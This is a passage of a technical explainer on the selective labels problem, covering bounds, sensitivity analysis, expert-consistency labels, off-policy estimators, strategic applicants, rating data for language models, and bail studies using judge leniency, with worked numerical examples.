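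For example, suppose an old rule predicts default for 100 applicants with identical files, and a new rule predicts that all 100 will repay. The lender accepted 80 of them anyway, and 64 repaid. On those 80, the old rule made 64 mistakes and the new rule made 16. Even if all 20 refused applicants would have defaulted, the new rule's total would be 36, so it makes at least 28 fewer mistakes than the old one. If the lender had instead accepted 40 applicants, of whom 32 repaid, the old rule would have 32 known mistakes and the new rule 8. But the new rule could also be wrong about all 60 refused applicants, so you couldn't tell from the records which rule was better.

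The paper proves that if the existing algorithm falls short of the frontier under this most favourable filling of the missing labels, there is a single algorithm that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever those labels are. The result requires some labelled cases of each kind, with both outcomes represented. The researchers are still working on finite-sample estimation and empirical applications, so it isn't yet clear how often real data would allow this conclusion.

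### Stating how different the refused applicants may be

Few people in lending would believe that all 400 refused applicants would have defaulted, or that none would. Suppose the lender's staff think that between 10% and 30% of them would have. The overall default rate would then be between 0.06 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 10% and 0.06 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 18%. This assumption narrows the range from 40 percentage points to 8, but the lender's records cannot confirm it.

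Working out how a conclusion changes with such an assumption is called sensitivity analysis. Rambachan and colleagues developed a general version for selective labels. For each set of features x, the researcher states a lowest and a highest plausible value, L(x) and H(x), for r(x) − a(x), the amount by which refused applicants are riskier than accepted ones with the same file. The true default rate for that kind of applicant then lies between

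a(x) + (1 − e(x)) × L(x) and a(x) + (1 − e(x)) × H(x).

If L and H are both zero, outcomes are missing at random. If they are as wide as possible, the formula gives the worst-case bounds.

Suppose the lender assumes that refused applicants are no safer than accepted ones with the same payment record, and at most 5 points riskier. It refused only 10% of applicants with no late payments, so the default rate for that whole group is between 6% and 6.5%. It refused 70% of applicants with late payments, so the rate for that group is between 22% and 25.5%. The overall rate is then between 14% and 16%. This range is narrower than 10% to 18% because the lender now has to judge only the differences in risk that the payment record doesn't capture.

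The limits can come from evidence as well as judgement. Other lenders may have records of whether refused applicants defaulted on other credit, which is a proxy for whether they would have defaulted on this loan. Limits can also come from random assignment of cases to decision makers who differ in leniency. Many earlier methods require researchers to judge how strongly the unrecorded information influenced the decision. Rambachan and colleagues think this is hard to judge when other people made the decisions in the past, and harder still when several people had a say. Their framework can translate such assumptions into limits on the outcome gap, which a credit manager is more likely to have a view about.

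They tried the method on personal loan applications to a large Australian bank. Changing the assumptions about unrecorded information changed which applicants the models rated as low risk, enough that it could substantially affect who got credit. They also evaluated an existing credit score. When they ignored unrecorded information, the score appeared more accurate for higher-income applicants than for lower-income ones. They then calculated the breakdown level, the amount of unrecorded confounding at which this difference would disappear.

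Suppose the invented lender would lose money by accepting every applicant if more than 15% defaulted. The estimated default rate is 14% if outcomes are missing at random, and it rises by 0.4 of a percentage point for every point by which refused applicants are riskier than accepted ones with the same record. The breakdown level is therefore a gap of 2.5 points, above which accepting everyone would be unprofitable. A gap that large seems quite likely given what loan officers can learn in an interview, so the lender should not rely on the 14% estimate.

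This kind of sensitivity analysis compares refused applicants with accepted ones, so Rambachan and colleagues assume overlap throughout, meaning that every kind of applicant has some chance of being accepted. If the lender has never accepted a certain kind of applicant, a(x) is undefined, and the default rate for that kind could be anything from 0% to 100%.

### Cases that experts always refuse

Gaps in overlap are especially likely when decision makers are skilled. In New Hampshire, judges may have to detain defendants arrested for murder or for allegedly violating a domestic violence protective order. The charge is recorded, but if judges always detain these defendants, a model will have no labels for them. It may learn from released defendants that older people with no earlier arrests are safe, and therefore give a low risk score to a 60-year-old charged with murder. Doctors create the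 same gap when they never test patients in whom they can confidently rule out a disease.

In their 2018 paper, De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that selective labels differ from ordinary sampling problems because the people who determine which labels exist are trying to predict those same labels. As a result, the cases that are easiest to predict are the most likely to have no label.

Their remedy treats consistent expert decisions as labels. They first train a second model to predict the expert's decision from the recorded features. Its training data has no missing labels, because every case received a decision. If the model predicts less than a 5% chance of the decision that reveals the outcome, they label the case with the outcome the experts evidently expected. All other cases keep their observed labels or stay unlabelled.

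This resembles recording "no offence" for every detained defendant, but it fills in labels only where experts almost always agree, and it uses the experts' forecast as the label. If every judge would detain a defendant, they presumably expect that he would offend if released, so his label would be "offence".

The researchers tested the idea on calls to the child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The data covered 83,311 referrals from 2010 to 2014, involving 47,305 children, with more than 800 variables for each referral. The outcome was whether the child was placed outside the home within 730 days of the call. Adding the expert labels made no difference to the model's overall accuracy. Staff were rarely consistent enough in ruling out calls for the decision model to predict those decisions with confidence, so the method had few labels to add.

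They then altered the data to create a stronger pattern, keeping the real records only for calls with more than a 90% predicted chance of investigation and marking all the others as uninvestigated and harmless. A model trained only on the investigated calls gave poor predictions for the others. The problem showed up when the model was tested with the expert labels included, but not when it was tested on investigated calls alone. This shows how serious a gap in overlap can be, but it is weak evidence for the remedy, because the researchers built the data so that the experts were always right about the calls they ruled out.

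A high predicted chance of refusal can also reflect one person's habits. If a single employee takes every call on weekend nights and never refers any for investigation, the decision model will be confident about those calls, even though nobody else has judged similar ones. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by estimating how the predicted decision would change if each expert's past cases counted slightly more. The method treats a case as consistent only if the prediction doesn't depend heavily on a few people.

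The 2021 version also replaces some observed labels. If staff consistently investigate a certain kind of call, the method labels such calls as high risk even when no placement followed. It does this because placement is an incomplete measure of danger, since the county can often make a child safer without removing the child from home. The researchers trained models on 46,544 calls and checked them against two outcomes not used in training: whether the investigator found the allegation substantiated, and whether the county offered the family services. Among the quarter of investigated calls that each model scored highest, the model with expert labels identified considerably more substantiated cases and more families offered services than a model trained on placements alone. The two models predicted placements about equally well.

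These results support using expert decisions to make up for a narrow outcome measure. They provide little evidence about gaps in overlap, because the researchers could check the models only on investigated calls. The improvement probably came mostly from calls that staff consistently investigated, which already had labels.

The method relies on experts being right when they agree. The 2021 paper tests this with 20 simulated triage experts and vital signs from real emergency department patients. When the experts judged most patients very accurately but one group poorly, the model with expert labels had an area under the ROC curve of about 0.86, compared with 0.80 for a model trained on outcomes alone. The researchers then made the experts biased against women.

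| How the simulated experts treated women | Trained on outcomes alone | With expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the experts turned away every woman | 0.795 | 0.816 |
| All experts turned away 80% of women who needed priority | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| One expert saw 95% of the women and turned them all away | 0.795 | 0.801 |
| All experts turned away every woman | 0.795 | 0.602 |

The method still worked when the experts' bias was partial or when only some of them were biased. It failed badly when all of them turned away every woman, because it treated their prejudice as knowledge. Prejudice and knowledge can look identical in real data, because the method relies on the experts' judgement in the cases where there are no outcomes to check it against.

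De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest comparing how often the model selects each group with and without the expert labels. In the simulation where the method failed, the gap between women and men shifted by 59 percentage points, compared with 10 to 21 points in the other biased simulations. A large shift is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove bias, since experts may be correcting a bad outcome measure. In the child welfare data, among the quarter of calls that the model scored highest, 50.0% involved at least one Black child when the model used expert labels and 48.8% when it didn't.

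Another option they describe is for the model to give no score when experts consistently agree, and leave those cases to people. This keeps the model from extrapolating to cases it has never seen and from learning the experts' prejudices in those cases. But if the experts are wrong, they will go on making the same decisions, and there will be no new labels to correct them.

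## Off-policy correction

When outcomes are missing at random and every kind of applicant has some chance of a loan, a lender can replace the range of possible default rates with a single estimate. This is a case of off-policy correction, which estimates how a new policy or model would perform, using data gathered under another policy. In the simplest version, the old policy is the loan officers' decisions and the new one is to accept everybody.

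### Inverse-probability weighting

If a lender accepts one in five applicants of some kind, each accepted applicant has to represent five people: herself and four others whom the lender refused. Inverse-probability weighting therefore counts each observed outcome by one divided by its observation probability. For n applicants, the estimated default rate is

(1/n) × Σ DᵢYᵢ / e(Xᵢ),

where an applicant whom the lender refused adds zero to the sum. An applicant with features x adds, on average,

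E[DY / e(x) | X = x] = e(x) × P(Y(1) = 1 | X = x, D = 1) / e(x)

= P(Y(1) = 1 | X = x, D = 1)

= P(Y(1) = 1 | X = x).

The first line multiplies the chance of acceptance by the default rate among accepted applicants. In the second line, e(x) cancels, which requires e(x) to be nonzero. The third line follows from the missing-at-random assumption. Averaging over all kinds of applicant gives the default rate the lender wanted.

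Suppose 1,000 applicants are of type A, whom the lender accepts with probability 0.9 and who default 5% of the time. Another 1,000 are of type B, whom it accepts with probability 0.2 and who default 30% of the time. Ignoring chance variation, the lender's records look like this.

| Type | Applicants | Accepted | Defaults | Weight | Weighted defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 900 | 45 | 1/0.9 | 50 |
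| B | 1,000 | 200 | 60 | 1/0.2 | 300 |
| Both | 2,000 | 1,100 | 105 | | 350 |

The observed default rate is 105/1,100, or 9.5%. The weighted rate is 350/2,000, or 17.5%, which is the default rate the lender would see if it accepted everyone.

To evaluate a policy that would still refuse some people, the analyst weights each observed loan by the new policy's acceptance probability divided by the old policy's. If the old policy accepted 90% of type A and 20% of type B, and the new one would accept 90% and 60%, the weights are 0.9/0.9 = 1 and 0.6/0.2 = 3. The 105 observed defaults, 45 from type A and 60 from type B, then represent 45 + 180 = 225 defaults among 1,500 loans, or 15%. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues note in *Sample-efficient Nonstationary Policy Evaluation for Contextual Bandits* that the lender only has to log the probability of the decision it took in each case, and doesn't need to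 reconstruct the rest of its old policy.

### Imputation and the doubly robust estimator

The lender could instead fill in the missing outcomes. It fits a model m(x) to the accepted applicants, uses it to predict a default rate for every applicant, including the refused ones, and averages the predictions. If the model predicts 5% for type A and 30% for type B, the average is again 17.5%. Because imputation doesn't divide by small probabilities, its estimates vary less from sample to sample than weighted ones.

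It depends on the model being right. A model that didn't distinguish the two types and predicted 10% for everybody would give 10%, however many loans the lender had on file. Wang, in *Off-policy Learning in Theory and in the Wild*, expects such bias in practice because no outcome model is exactly right.

The doubly robust estimator starts with the model's prediction for everyone and then uses the observed outcomes to correct it:

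(1/n) × Σ [ m(Xᵢ) + (Dᵢ / ê(Xᵢ)) × (Yᵢ − m(Xᵢ)) ].

Here ê(x) is the observation probability the analyst uses, which may differ from the true e(x). The steps below use the crude model and the correct probabilities.

| Type | Predicted defaults, all applicants | Predicted defaults, accepted | Actual defaults, accepted | Weighted gap | Corrected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 90 | 45 | −45/0.9 = −50 | 50 |
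| B | 100 | 20 | 60 | +40/0.2 = +200 | 300 |

The total is 350, so the estimate is 17.5% even though the model was wrong about both types.

Now suppose the model is right but the analyst wrongly believes that every applicant had a 0.5 chance of acceptance. Weighting alone would give (45/0.5 + 60/0.5)/2,000 = 10.5%. The doubly robust estimate is still 17.5%, because the weights multiply only the gap between actual and predicted defaults, which is zero when the model is right.

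The general reason is a short calculation. Let p(x) be the true default rate among applicants with features x. The doubly robust formula gives, on average, m(x) + (e(x)/ê(x)) × (p(x) − m(x)), so its error is

(m(x) − p(x)) × (1 − e(x)/ê(x)).

The error is the model's mistake times a factor that measures the mistake in the probability, so it is zero if either is zero and smaller than both if both are small.

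When the model and the probabilities are both badly wrong, the doubly robust estimate can be worse than imputation or weighting alone. With the 10% model and the 0.5 probabilities, imputation gives 10%, weighting gives 10.5%, and the doubly robust estimate is 9.5%, which is furthest from the truth.

### Variance and large weights

In the example, each loan to a type B applicant counts five times, so one unexpected default among them changes the estimate by as much as five would if the lender had accepted everyone. An applicant with default rate p and observation probability e contributes a variance of p/e − p² to the weighted sum, which grows without limit as e approaches zero. The table below shows the effect of changing only the chance that the lender accepts type B, with the same 2,000 applicants.

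| Chance of accepting type B | Expected type B loans | Standard error of the estimated 17.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 200 | 1.9 points |
| 0.02 | 20 | 6.1 points |
| 0.002 | 2 | 19.4 points |

It's natural to hope that a better formula would avoid this. Wang presents a result proved with Alekh Agarwal and Miroslav Dudík in 2017, which shows that in general none can. Let ρ be the weight on a case, σ the spread of outcomes among cases with identical features, and R the highest that the average outcome could be. For any estimator, the worst-case mean squared error is at least a constant times

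(1/n) × (E[ρ²σ²] + E[ρ²R²]).

Inverse-probability weighting reaches this bound up to a constant factor. For a policy of accepting everyone, the average of ρ² equals the average of 1/e(x). In the example this average is about 3.1. If the lender accepted type B only 2% of the time, it would be 25.6, and the lender would need roughly eight times as many applications for the same guarantee.

The bound applies when the default rate might change arbitrarily from one applicant to the next. If the rate changes smoothly with income and debt, a well-chosen model can estimate missing outcomes from similar applicants and do better than the bound. Dudík and colleagues make the same kind of calculation for the doubly robust estimator. If outcomes are between 0 and 1 and no weight exceeds M, the average square of a case's contribution is at most 3 + M.

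One way to limit the effect of large weights is self-normalised weighting, which divides the weighted sum of outcomes by the sum of the weights instead of by n. Suppose that by luck the lender accepts 230 type B applicants instead of the expected 200, and 69 of them default. Plain weighting gives (50 + 345)/2,000 = 19.8%. The weights add up to 1,000 + 1,150 = 2,150, so the self-normalised estimate is 395/2,150 = 18.4%, which is closer to the truth. The self-normalised estimate also can't exceed 100%. If a lender accepts two out of ten applicants when each had a 0.1 chance of acceptance, and both default, plain weighting gives a default rate of 200%, while self-normalised weighting gives 100%. Self-normalising introduces a small bias that disappears as the data grow.

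Clipping caps the weights. With a cap of 3, the 60 type B defaults count as 180 instead of 300, and the estimate falls from 17.5% to 11.5%. In general, clipping at c removes a share 1 − c × e(x) of the expected defaults among applicants whose observation probability is below 1/c. For type B, that is 1 − 3 × 0.2 = 40%. This bias does not shrink as the sample grows, so clipping lowers the mean squared error only when it reduces the variance by more than the squared bias.

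Wang, Agarwal and Dudík's method, SWITCH, keeps weights below a threshold and uses an outcome model wherever the weight would be above it. With a threshold of 3, it would use weights for type A and the model for type B. This avoids the automatic underestimate from clipping, but the estimate then depends on the model for the applicant types with the fewest labels.

### Strict cut-offs and unrecorded information

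If the lender refuses every type B applicant, there are no type B loans to weight. Plain weighting then gives 50/2,000 = 2.5%, as if no type B applicant would default. Self-normalised weighting gives 50/1,000 = 5%, as if type B applicants would default at the same rate as type A. The true rate is still 17.5%. A doubly robust estimate would rely on the model's prediction for type B, with no observed outcomes to correct it.

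The lender usually also doesn't know the observation probabilities and has to estimate them, typically by fitting a model that predicts past decisions from recorded features. This method fails when officers used information that isn't in the file. Suppose the 1,000 type B applicants are of two sorts that the officer could tell apart in the interview.

| What the officer noticed | Applicants | Chance of acceptance | Accepted | Default rate | Defaults among accepted |
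|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A signed contract for a better job | 200 | 0.6 | 120 | 20% | 24 |
| No contract | 800 | 0.1 | 80 | 45% | 36 |

The file looks the same as before, with 200 type B loans and 60 defaults, so the analyst estimates an acceptance probability of 0.2 and a default rate of 30%. Weighting by the officer's actual acceptance probabilities would give 24/0.6 + 36/0.1 = 400 defaults, a rate of 40%. Across all 2,000 applicants, the true default rate is 22.5%, but the analyst's estimate is 17.5%.

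The estimate of 0.2 is accurate as an average over type B, so checking it against past decisions would not reveal a problem. The doubly robust estimator doesn't help either, because its outcome model learns the same 30% from the same loans, which makes both of its parts wrong for the same reason.

### Responses to the new policy

All these methods correct for a decision's influence on whether a label exists, but not for a model's influence on the label's value, because they take the observed outcomes as they are. Dudík and colleagues explicitly assume that the distribution of outcomes for a given case and decision stays the same over time.

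Suppose the type B borrowers paid 14% interest because of their scores, and only 20% of them would have defaulted at 6%. The weighted estimate of 17.5% is right for a lender that accepts everyone and keeps charging type B 14%. A lender that accepted everyone at 6% would have a default rate of 12.5%. Reweighting the old loans could not give that figure, because no type B borrower paid 6%.

Policies can also change who applies and what their files contain. Suppose the lender announces that it will accept every type A applicant and refuse every type B. Weighting the old loans predicts 1,000 loans and 50 defaults. But after the announcement, 400 of the type B applicants make their files look like type A files. If only their files have changed, they still default 30% of the time, and the lender gets 170 defaults on 1,400 loans, or 12.1%. If they have paid down their debts and become as reliable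 as type A applicants, it gets 70 defaults on 1,400 loans, or 5%.

In *Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility*, Bong (2026) distinguishes pure gaming, which changes only the applicant's file, from productive investment, which is a real improvement. The paper analyses gaming, using the example of a subsidised programme that helps people build credit. Applicants can improve their record by becoming authorised users on someone else's long-standing credit card, which may do nothing for their finances.

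Let τ(x) be how much the programme would benefit someone whose original features are x. In Bong's model, a person games the rule if the burden of the easiest change that would qualify them is no greater than the value of a place to them. Gaming changes the policy's value by the population average of τ(x), with τ(x) set to zero for everyone except those who game the rule and would have been refused on their original features. Gaming therefore improves the policy if the programme would benefit these people on average, and worsens it if the programme would harm them.

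When everyone faces the same cost of changing their record, the institution can admit exactly the right people by raising its threshold by a fixed amount. When costs differ between groups, this isn't possible with a single threshold. Bong gives an example in which one group can raise its apparent benefit by up to 0.90 and another by only 0.35. A threshold of 0.90 keeps out everyone the programme would harm, but it also excludes people in the second group whose true benefit is between 0 and 0.55.

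Bong assumes that the institution can already estimate τ(x) for the original features. A lender that sees only the features people submit after adjusting them can't tell an applicant who was always type A from one who recently became type A. In *Off-Policy Evaluation with Strategic Agents via Local Disclosure*, Vo, Reddy and colleagues (2026) propose a way to collect both the original and the adjusted features. The lender doesn't publish its rule. If it refuses an application, it suggests at least two changes and gives the chance of approval after each. The applicant makes whichever change is worthwhile, or none, and may apply again.

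The bank can now use each person's original and revised features to estimate how costly people find such changes, and so predict how applicants would respond to a different policy. It then applies a doubly robust estimator to the predicted applicants. Vo and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true value if, among other things, people consider only the suggested changes and their sensitivity to cost follows a log-normal distribution.

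They also model repayment as depending only on the revised features and on random events after the decision. In their model, someone who has just paid off a debt is therefore as likely to repay as someone with the same file who never had the debt. That assumption would be wrong for Bong's authorised users. Vo and colleagues acknowledge that in many real settings the unrecorded influences on repayment are related to applicants' features.

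### Ratings of language-model answers

Companies that run language models also have selective labels. They learn whether a user liked an answer only if the system gave that answer and the user rated it. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Recommendations with Missing-Not-At-Random Rewards* (Takahashi, Maru and Shoji, 2025) addresses the same situation in recommender systems by combining the probability that the system showed an item with the probability that the log contains the user's response.

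The first probability is hard to use for a language model because the model can produce so many different answers. Suppose a new model makes each of the 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) in an old answer 10% more likely. The ratio of the new probability to the old is then 1.1 to the power of 100, or about 13,800, so one rating would count thousands of times.

Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, avoided this by evaluating only two coarse choices: which tool the model used, if any, and whether it answered briefly or in detail. Their system was a health coach that answered questions about data from users' wearable devices. Seven students used it over several days and rated 280 of its 350 replies. For satisfaction, the researchers used a doubly robust estimate with both probabilities. Each reply contributed

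predicted rating under the new policy + (M/p) × w × (actual rating − predicted rating for the reply given),

where M is 1 if the student rated the reply and 0 otherwise, p is the estimated chance of a rating, and w is the new policy's probability for the choices made divided by the old one's. If the coach had a 0.25 chance of searching the web in some situation, and the new policy always would in the same style, w is 4. With a 0.8 chance of a rating, the reply's full weight is 5.

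Always using a tool got a combined score of 0.304 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.524), and never using one got 0.044 (95% interval −0.045 to 0.198). The intervals overlap, and the result depends on how the combined score weights objective success and satisfaction according to each student's health literacy. Before this weighting, always using a tool did worse on both, scoring 0.229 against 0.328 for objective success and −0.654 against −0.623 for satisfaction.

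The estimates also point to harm for students with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities, but with only seven students across four groups, this could easily reflect one person's taste. The system hadn't logged its own probabilities either, so the researchers estimated them afterwards. For tool use, these estimates were off by about 16 percentage points on average. The researchers clipped weights at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of them.

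Users often choose the model themselves, for reasons that may be unrecorded. Someone who likes short summaries may pick a model known for brevity and then rate it highly. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, correct for this by using the fact that a language model, unlike a loan applicant, can be rerun. The operator runs every candidate model on stored prompts to get the answers that users never saw. To estimate how users would have scored those answers, the operator also needs a small experiment that assigns models to users at random. The operator learns from it how people score a given answer to a given prompt, and uses this to predict scores for the new answers. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that this recovers each model's true value, provided the user's unrecorded traits don't affect the answer once the prompt is fixed. That condition generally fails in long conversations,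 where users keep steering the model.

The usage logs aren't needed for the proof but can reduce the error. Jin and Syrgkanis tested this on 20 models' summaries of 48 news articles, which another language model had scored. They simulated logs of 20,000 ratings and experiments of 100, 200 or 800 ratings. The doubly robust correction lowered the average error in estimated model values from 0.048 to 0.039 when the scoring model was trained on the logs, but raised it from 0.084 to 0.161 when the scoring model was trained only on the experiment. The correction weights each experimental rating by the number of models compared, so with few ratings the noise it added outweighed the bias it removed.

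The other probability, that a user rates an answer at all, is harder to correct for because it depends on the user's satisfaction, which is what the rating measures. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, simulated this with UltraFeedback, a public set of model answers scored by GPT-4. They sorted 10,232 answers into 18 topics and counted an answer as satisfactory if it scored at least 7 out of 10. The true share of satisfactory answers was 62.5%. They then hid the scores and simulated users who rated answers more often in some topics than others, and more often when dissatisfied. The table gives the error of each estimate in percentage points.

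| How much likelier a dissatisfied user was to rate | Plain average of ratings | Weighted by topic | Model with assumptions about who rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No likelier | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| Up to 3 times | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| Up to 10 times | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| Up to 30 times | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

When only the topic affected who rated, inverse-probability weighting was almost exact. It failed when satisfaction also affected who rated, because the weights depended only on topic. Suppose 62.5% of the answers in a topic are satisfactory and dissatisfied users are ten times as likely to rate. Then only about 14% of that topic's ratings will be positive, and reweighting topics can't change that share.

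For each topic, the company knows what share of answers got a rating and what share of ratings were positive. Those two figures aren't enough to determine the three it wants: how many answers were satisfactory, how often satisfied users rate, and how often dissatisfied users rate. The model in the last column adds assumptions that about 7% of satisfied users rate and that dissatisfied users are around 2.5 times as likely to. At the "up to 10 times" setting, it estimated 54.8%, with a 95% interval from 37.6% to 72.0%, and its interval contained the true value in all 50 repeated simulations.

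This test favoured the method because satisfied users in the simulation rated between 2% and 12% of the time, depending on the topic, and the assumed 7% is the middle of that range. Morandi and Viswanathan claim that companies can determine both assumptions from their feedback channel, but this seems wrong for the second. If there are three negative ratings for every positive one, half of the answers may be satisfactory with dissatisfied users three times as likely to rate, or three quarters may be satisfactory with dissatisfied users nine times as likely.

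Some companies would rather learn from behaviour, such as whether a user copies an answer. In this data a missing label looks like a negative one, as it did when the clerk recorded "no offence" for detained defendants. A user who didn't copy an answer may have disliked it, or may have liked it but had no use for a copy. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies how to train a reward model from such data. A reward model scores answers so that developers can train a language model to produce better ones.

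ImplicitRM trains one model to predict whether the user liked an answer and another to predict whether the user is likely to act on it, for example by copying it. Suppose these give 0.6 and 0.5 for an answer the user didn't copy. The chance that the user liked the answer but didn't copy it is 0.3, and the total chance of no copy is 0.7, so the method treats the answer as having a 43% chance (0.3/0.7) of being liked.

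The researchers simulated copying on three public datasets of rated answers and measured how much of the variation in true preferences each reward model explained (R², where 1 is perfect).

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every uncopied answer as disliked | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Inverse-probability weighting | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
| Doubly robust | 0.103 | 0.231 | 0.501 |
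| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

The standard corrections sometimes did worse than no correction, because they too counted uncopied answers as disliked. The researchers also used the reward models to train Qwen2.5, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to be safer. It scored 0.926 on a test of resistance to harmful requests after training with ImplicitRM, and 0.838 after training with the uncorrected reward model.

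Wang and colleagues prove that their method is unbiased if its estimated probabilities are correct, but data on which answers users copy can't guarantee that on its own. For example, if users copy 30% of a certain kind of answer, they might like 60% of those answers and copy half of the ones they like, or like 30% and copy all of the ones they like.

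## Bail and judges of different leniency

Inverse-probability weighting goes wrong when decision makers act on information that isn't in the file, as judges probably do, because they see the defendant in person. Differences in leniency between judges help with this problem. Some judges release far more people than others, and in many courts a defendant's judge depends on little more than who is on duty. If cases reach judges more or less at random, strict and lenient judges see the same mix of defendants, including the same mix of unrecorded facts. The lenient judges then release some defendants whom the strict ones would have jailed, and the court learns what those defendants do.

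Economists call the judge an instrument, meaning something that affects the decision but is otherwise unconnected with the outcome. *The causal impact of bail on case outcomes for indigent defendants* (2017) measures a judge's leniency as the rate at which they grant release without bail for a given type of crime, relative to other judges in the same region, because judges in different regions may see very different defendants.

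### Contraction

Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, contraction, starts with the most lenient judge and uses the model to make her stricter. It has four steps.

1. Take all the cases that the most lenient judge heard. Suppose she heard 100 and released 90 defendants, of whom 20 failed, meaning that they missed court or committed a new crime.
2. Have the model rank those 90 by risk.
3. To reach an 80% release rate, detain the 10 whom the model ranks riskiest. Suppose 6 of them were among the 20 who failed.
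4. Count the remaining failures. There are 14 per 100 cases, to set against the record of a judge who released 80 of her own 100 defendants.

If 16 of the stricter judge's defendants failed, the model did better at the same release rate. The method requires no guesses about outcomes, because it counts only defendants who were released. The stricter judge may have used unrecorded information, but the comparison is still valid because her defendants resemble the lenient judge's and failures among those she released are recorded.

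Contraction can only lower the most lenient judge's release rate, so it can't assess a model above that rate. To assess the model at a 95% release rate, the analyst would have to release 5 of the 10 defendants she detained, and nobody knows what they would have done. The analyst could only give worst-case bounds of 20 to 25 failures per 100 cases, not an estimate.

A less obvious problem is that contraction keeps those 10 detentions, though the model on its own might not have made them. Suppose 8 of the 10 would have failed, and the judge could tell from the hearing. The model alone would detain only 4 of the 10 and release the other 6, of whom 5 would fail. To reach 20 detentions, it would also detain 16 of the people she released. If 8 of those 16 failed, the model's 80 releases would include 17 failures, 12 from her released group and 5 from her detained group. Contraction counts only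 14 because it credits the model with the judge's skill. Strictly, the method tests a court in which a lenient judge detains a few people and a model then detains some more. The gap between the two counts closes as the judge's release rate rises or as she and the model agree more about whom to detain.

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested this in simulations for *The Selective Labels Problem*, where they knew every defendant's true outcome and could give judges information that the model lacked. Contraction worked better when the most lenient judge released more people, when she and the model agreed more often, and when she had heard more cases. The number of cases matters a lot in practice. With 100 cases for each judge, the difference between failure rates of 14% and 16% has a standard error of about 5 points, so it could easily be due to chance. With 5,000 cases each, the standard error is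 about 0.7 points.

Real bail records contain no true figure to check an estimate against. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) summarises the bail result as showing that algorithms can outperform some judges, but calls contraction a heuristic. It instead formally treats the assignment of judges as an instrument, and examines when the records of several decision makers determine a model's performance exactly and when they only limit it to a range.

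### The New York study

Kleinberg and colleagues applied the same idea to about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City from 2008 to 2013 for whom a judge had to decide on release. They trained gradient boosted decision trees, which add up the predictions of many small trees, to predict outcomes from information available to the judge at the hearing, such as the current charge and the criminal record. They set aside about 203,000 cases for testing.

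The paper refers to the predicted outcome as "crime", but its main measure is whether the defendant failed to appear in court. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) explain in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* that the city's judges base their decisions on the risk of failure to appear.

The paper's best-known figures come from a policy simulation. If the city released defendants in order of predicted risk, crime could fall by up to 24.7% with no change in the number jailed, or jailing could fall by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. The simulation reorders all defendants, including those whom judges had jailed and whose outcomes were never observed. The researchers filled in these outcomes from released defendants with similar files, so both figures depend on the missing-at-random assumption and may overstate the gains.

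Several other results don't depend on filling in missing outcomes. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear. The court recorded these defendants' outcomes, so the 56.3% rate already reflects anything reassuring that judges may have seen in the people they released.

The researchers also grouped judges by leniency, comparing those who worked in the same place at about the same time. Starting from the defendants whom the most lenient group released, they used the model to choose more people to detain until the jailing rate matched that of a stricter group. These choices prevented more crime than the stricter judges' choices did. The stricter judges' extra detainees came from across the range of predicted risk, rather than only from the riskiest people remaining, and many had low predicted risk.

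That could still be sensible if the judges knew something about the low-scoring people they jailed. The researchers tested this by training a second model to predict each judge's decisions from the file. Its predictions average out the effects of anything unrecorded, such as the defendant's manner in court or the judge's mood that morning. If those effects mostly reflected the judge's knowledge, the real judge should have done better than the model, but the model did better. Judges may well have useful private information, but the noise that comes with it outweighs its benefit.

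### Judges with other aims

A judge who jails the "wrong" people may predict well but have a different goal. Kleinberg and colleagues checked the goals they thought most likely. In their simulations, using the model reduced every category of crime, including violent crime, and could do so while also reducing racial disparities in jailing. This rules out some explanations, but a judge might also care about a defendant's children or job, which those checks would not detect.

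Ashesh Rambachan later asked whether accurate forecasts could explain a judge's decisions at all. Suppose a judge considers missed court dates equally bad whatever the defendant's age. Among the older defendants she releases, 50% miss court. Comparisons with more lenient judges show that at most 40% of the younger defendants she detains would have missed court if released. No private information can justify these decisions, because she is releasing a riskier group and detaining a safer one. The pattern could be justified only if she considered a missed court date worse when the defendant was young.

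Rambachan applied a test of this kind to New York judges and estimated that at least 20% of them make systematic prediction mistakes, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. The true share could be higher, because a judge can pass the test and still forecast badly. This claim is much more modest than one might expect from the 2018 headline figures, and it depends on which characteristics the analyst thinks a judge may legitimately weigh.

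*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* reports a randomised trial in Wisconsin that was less favourable to algorithms. In a random subset of first hearings, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, a score computed from the defendant's age and record. The judge then chose between a signature bond, which releases the defendant on a promise to return, and cash bail.

Random assignment lets researchers compare error rates without knowing what jailed defendants would have done if released. In a simplified version of the trial, each half has 1,000 defendants, and the judge either releases or detains each one.

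| | Released and failed | Released and did not fail | Detained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without the score | 160 | 640 | 200 |
| Judge with the score | 140 | 660 | 200 |

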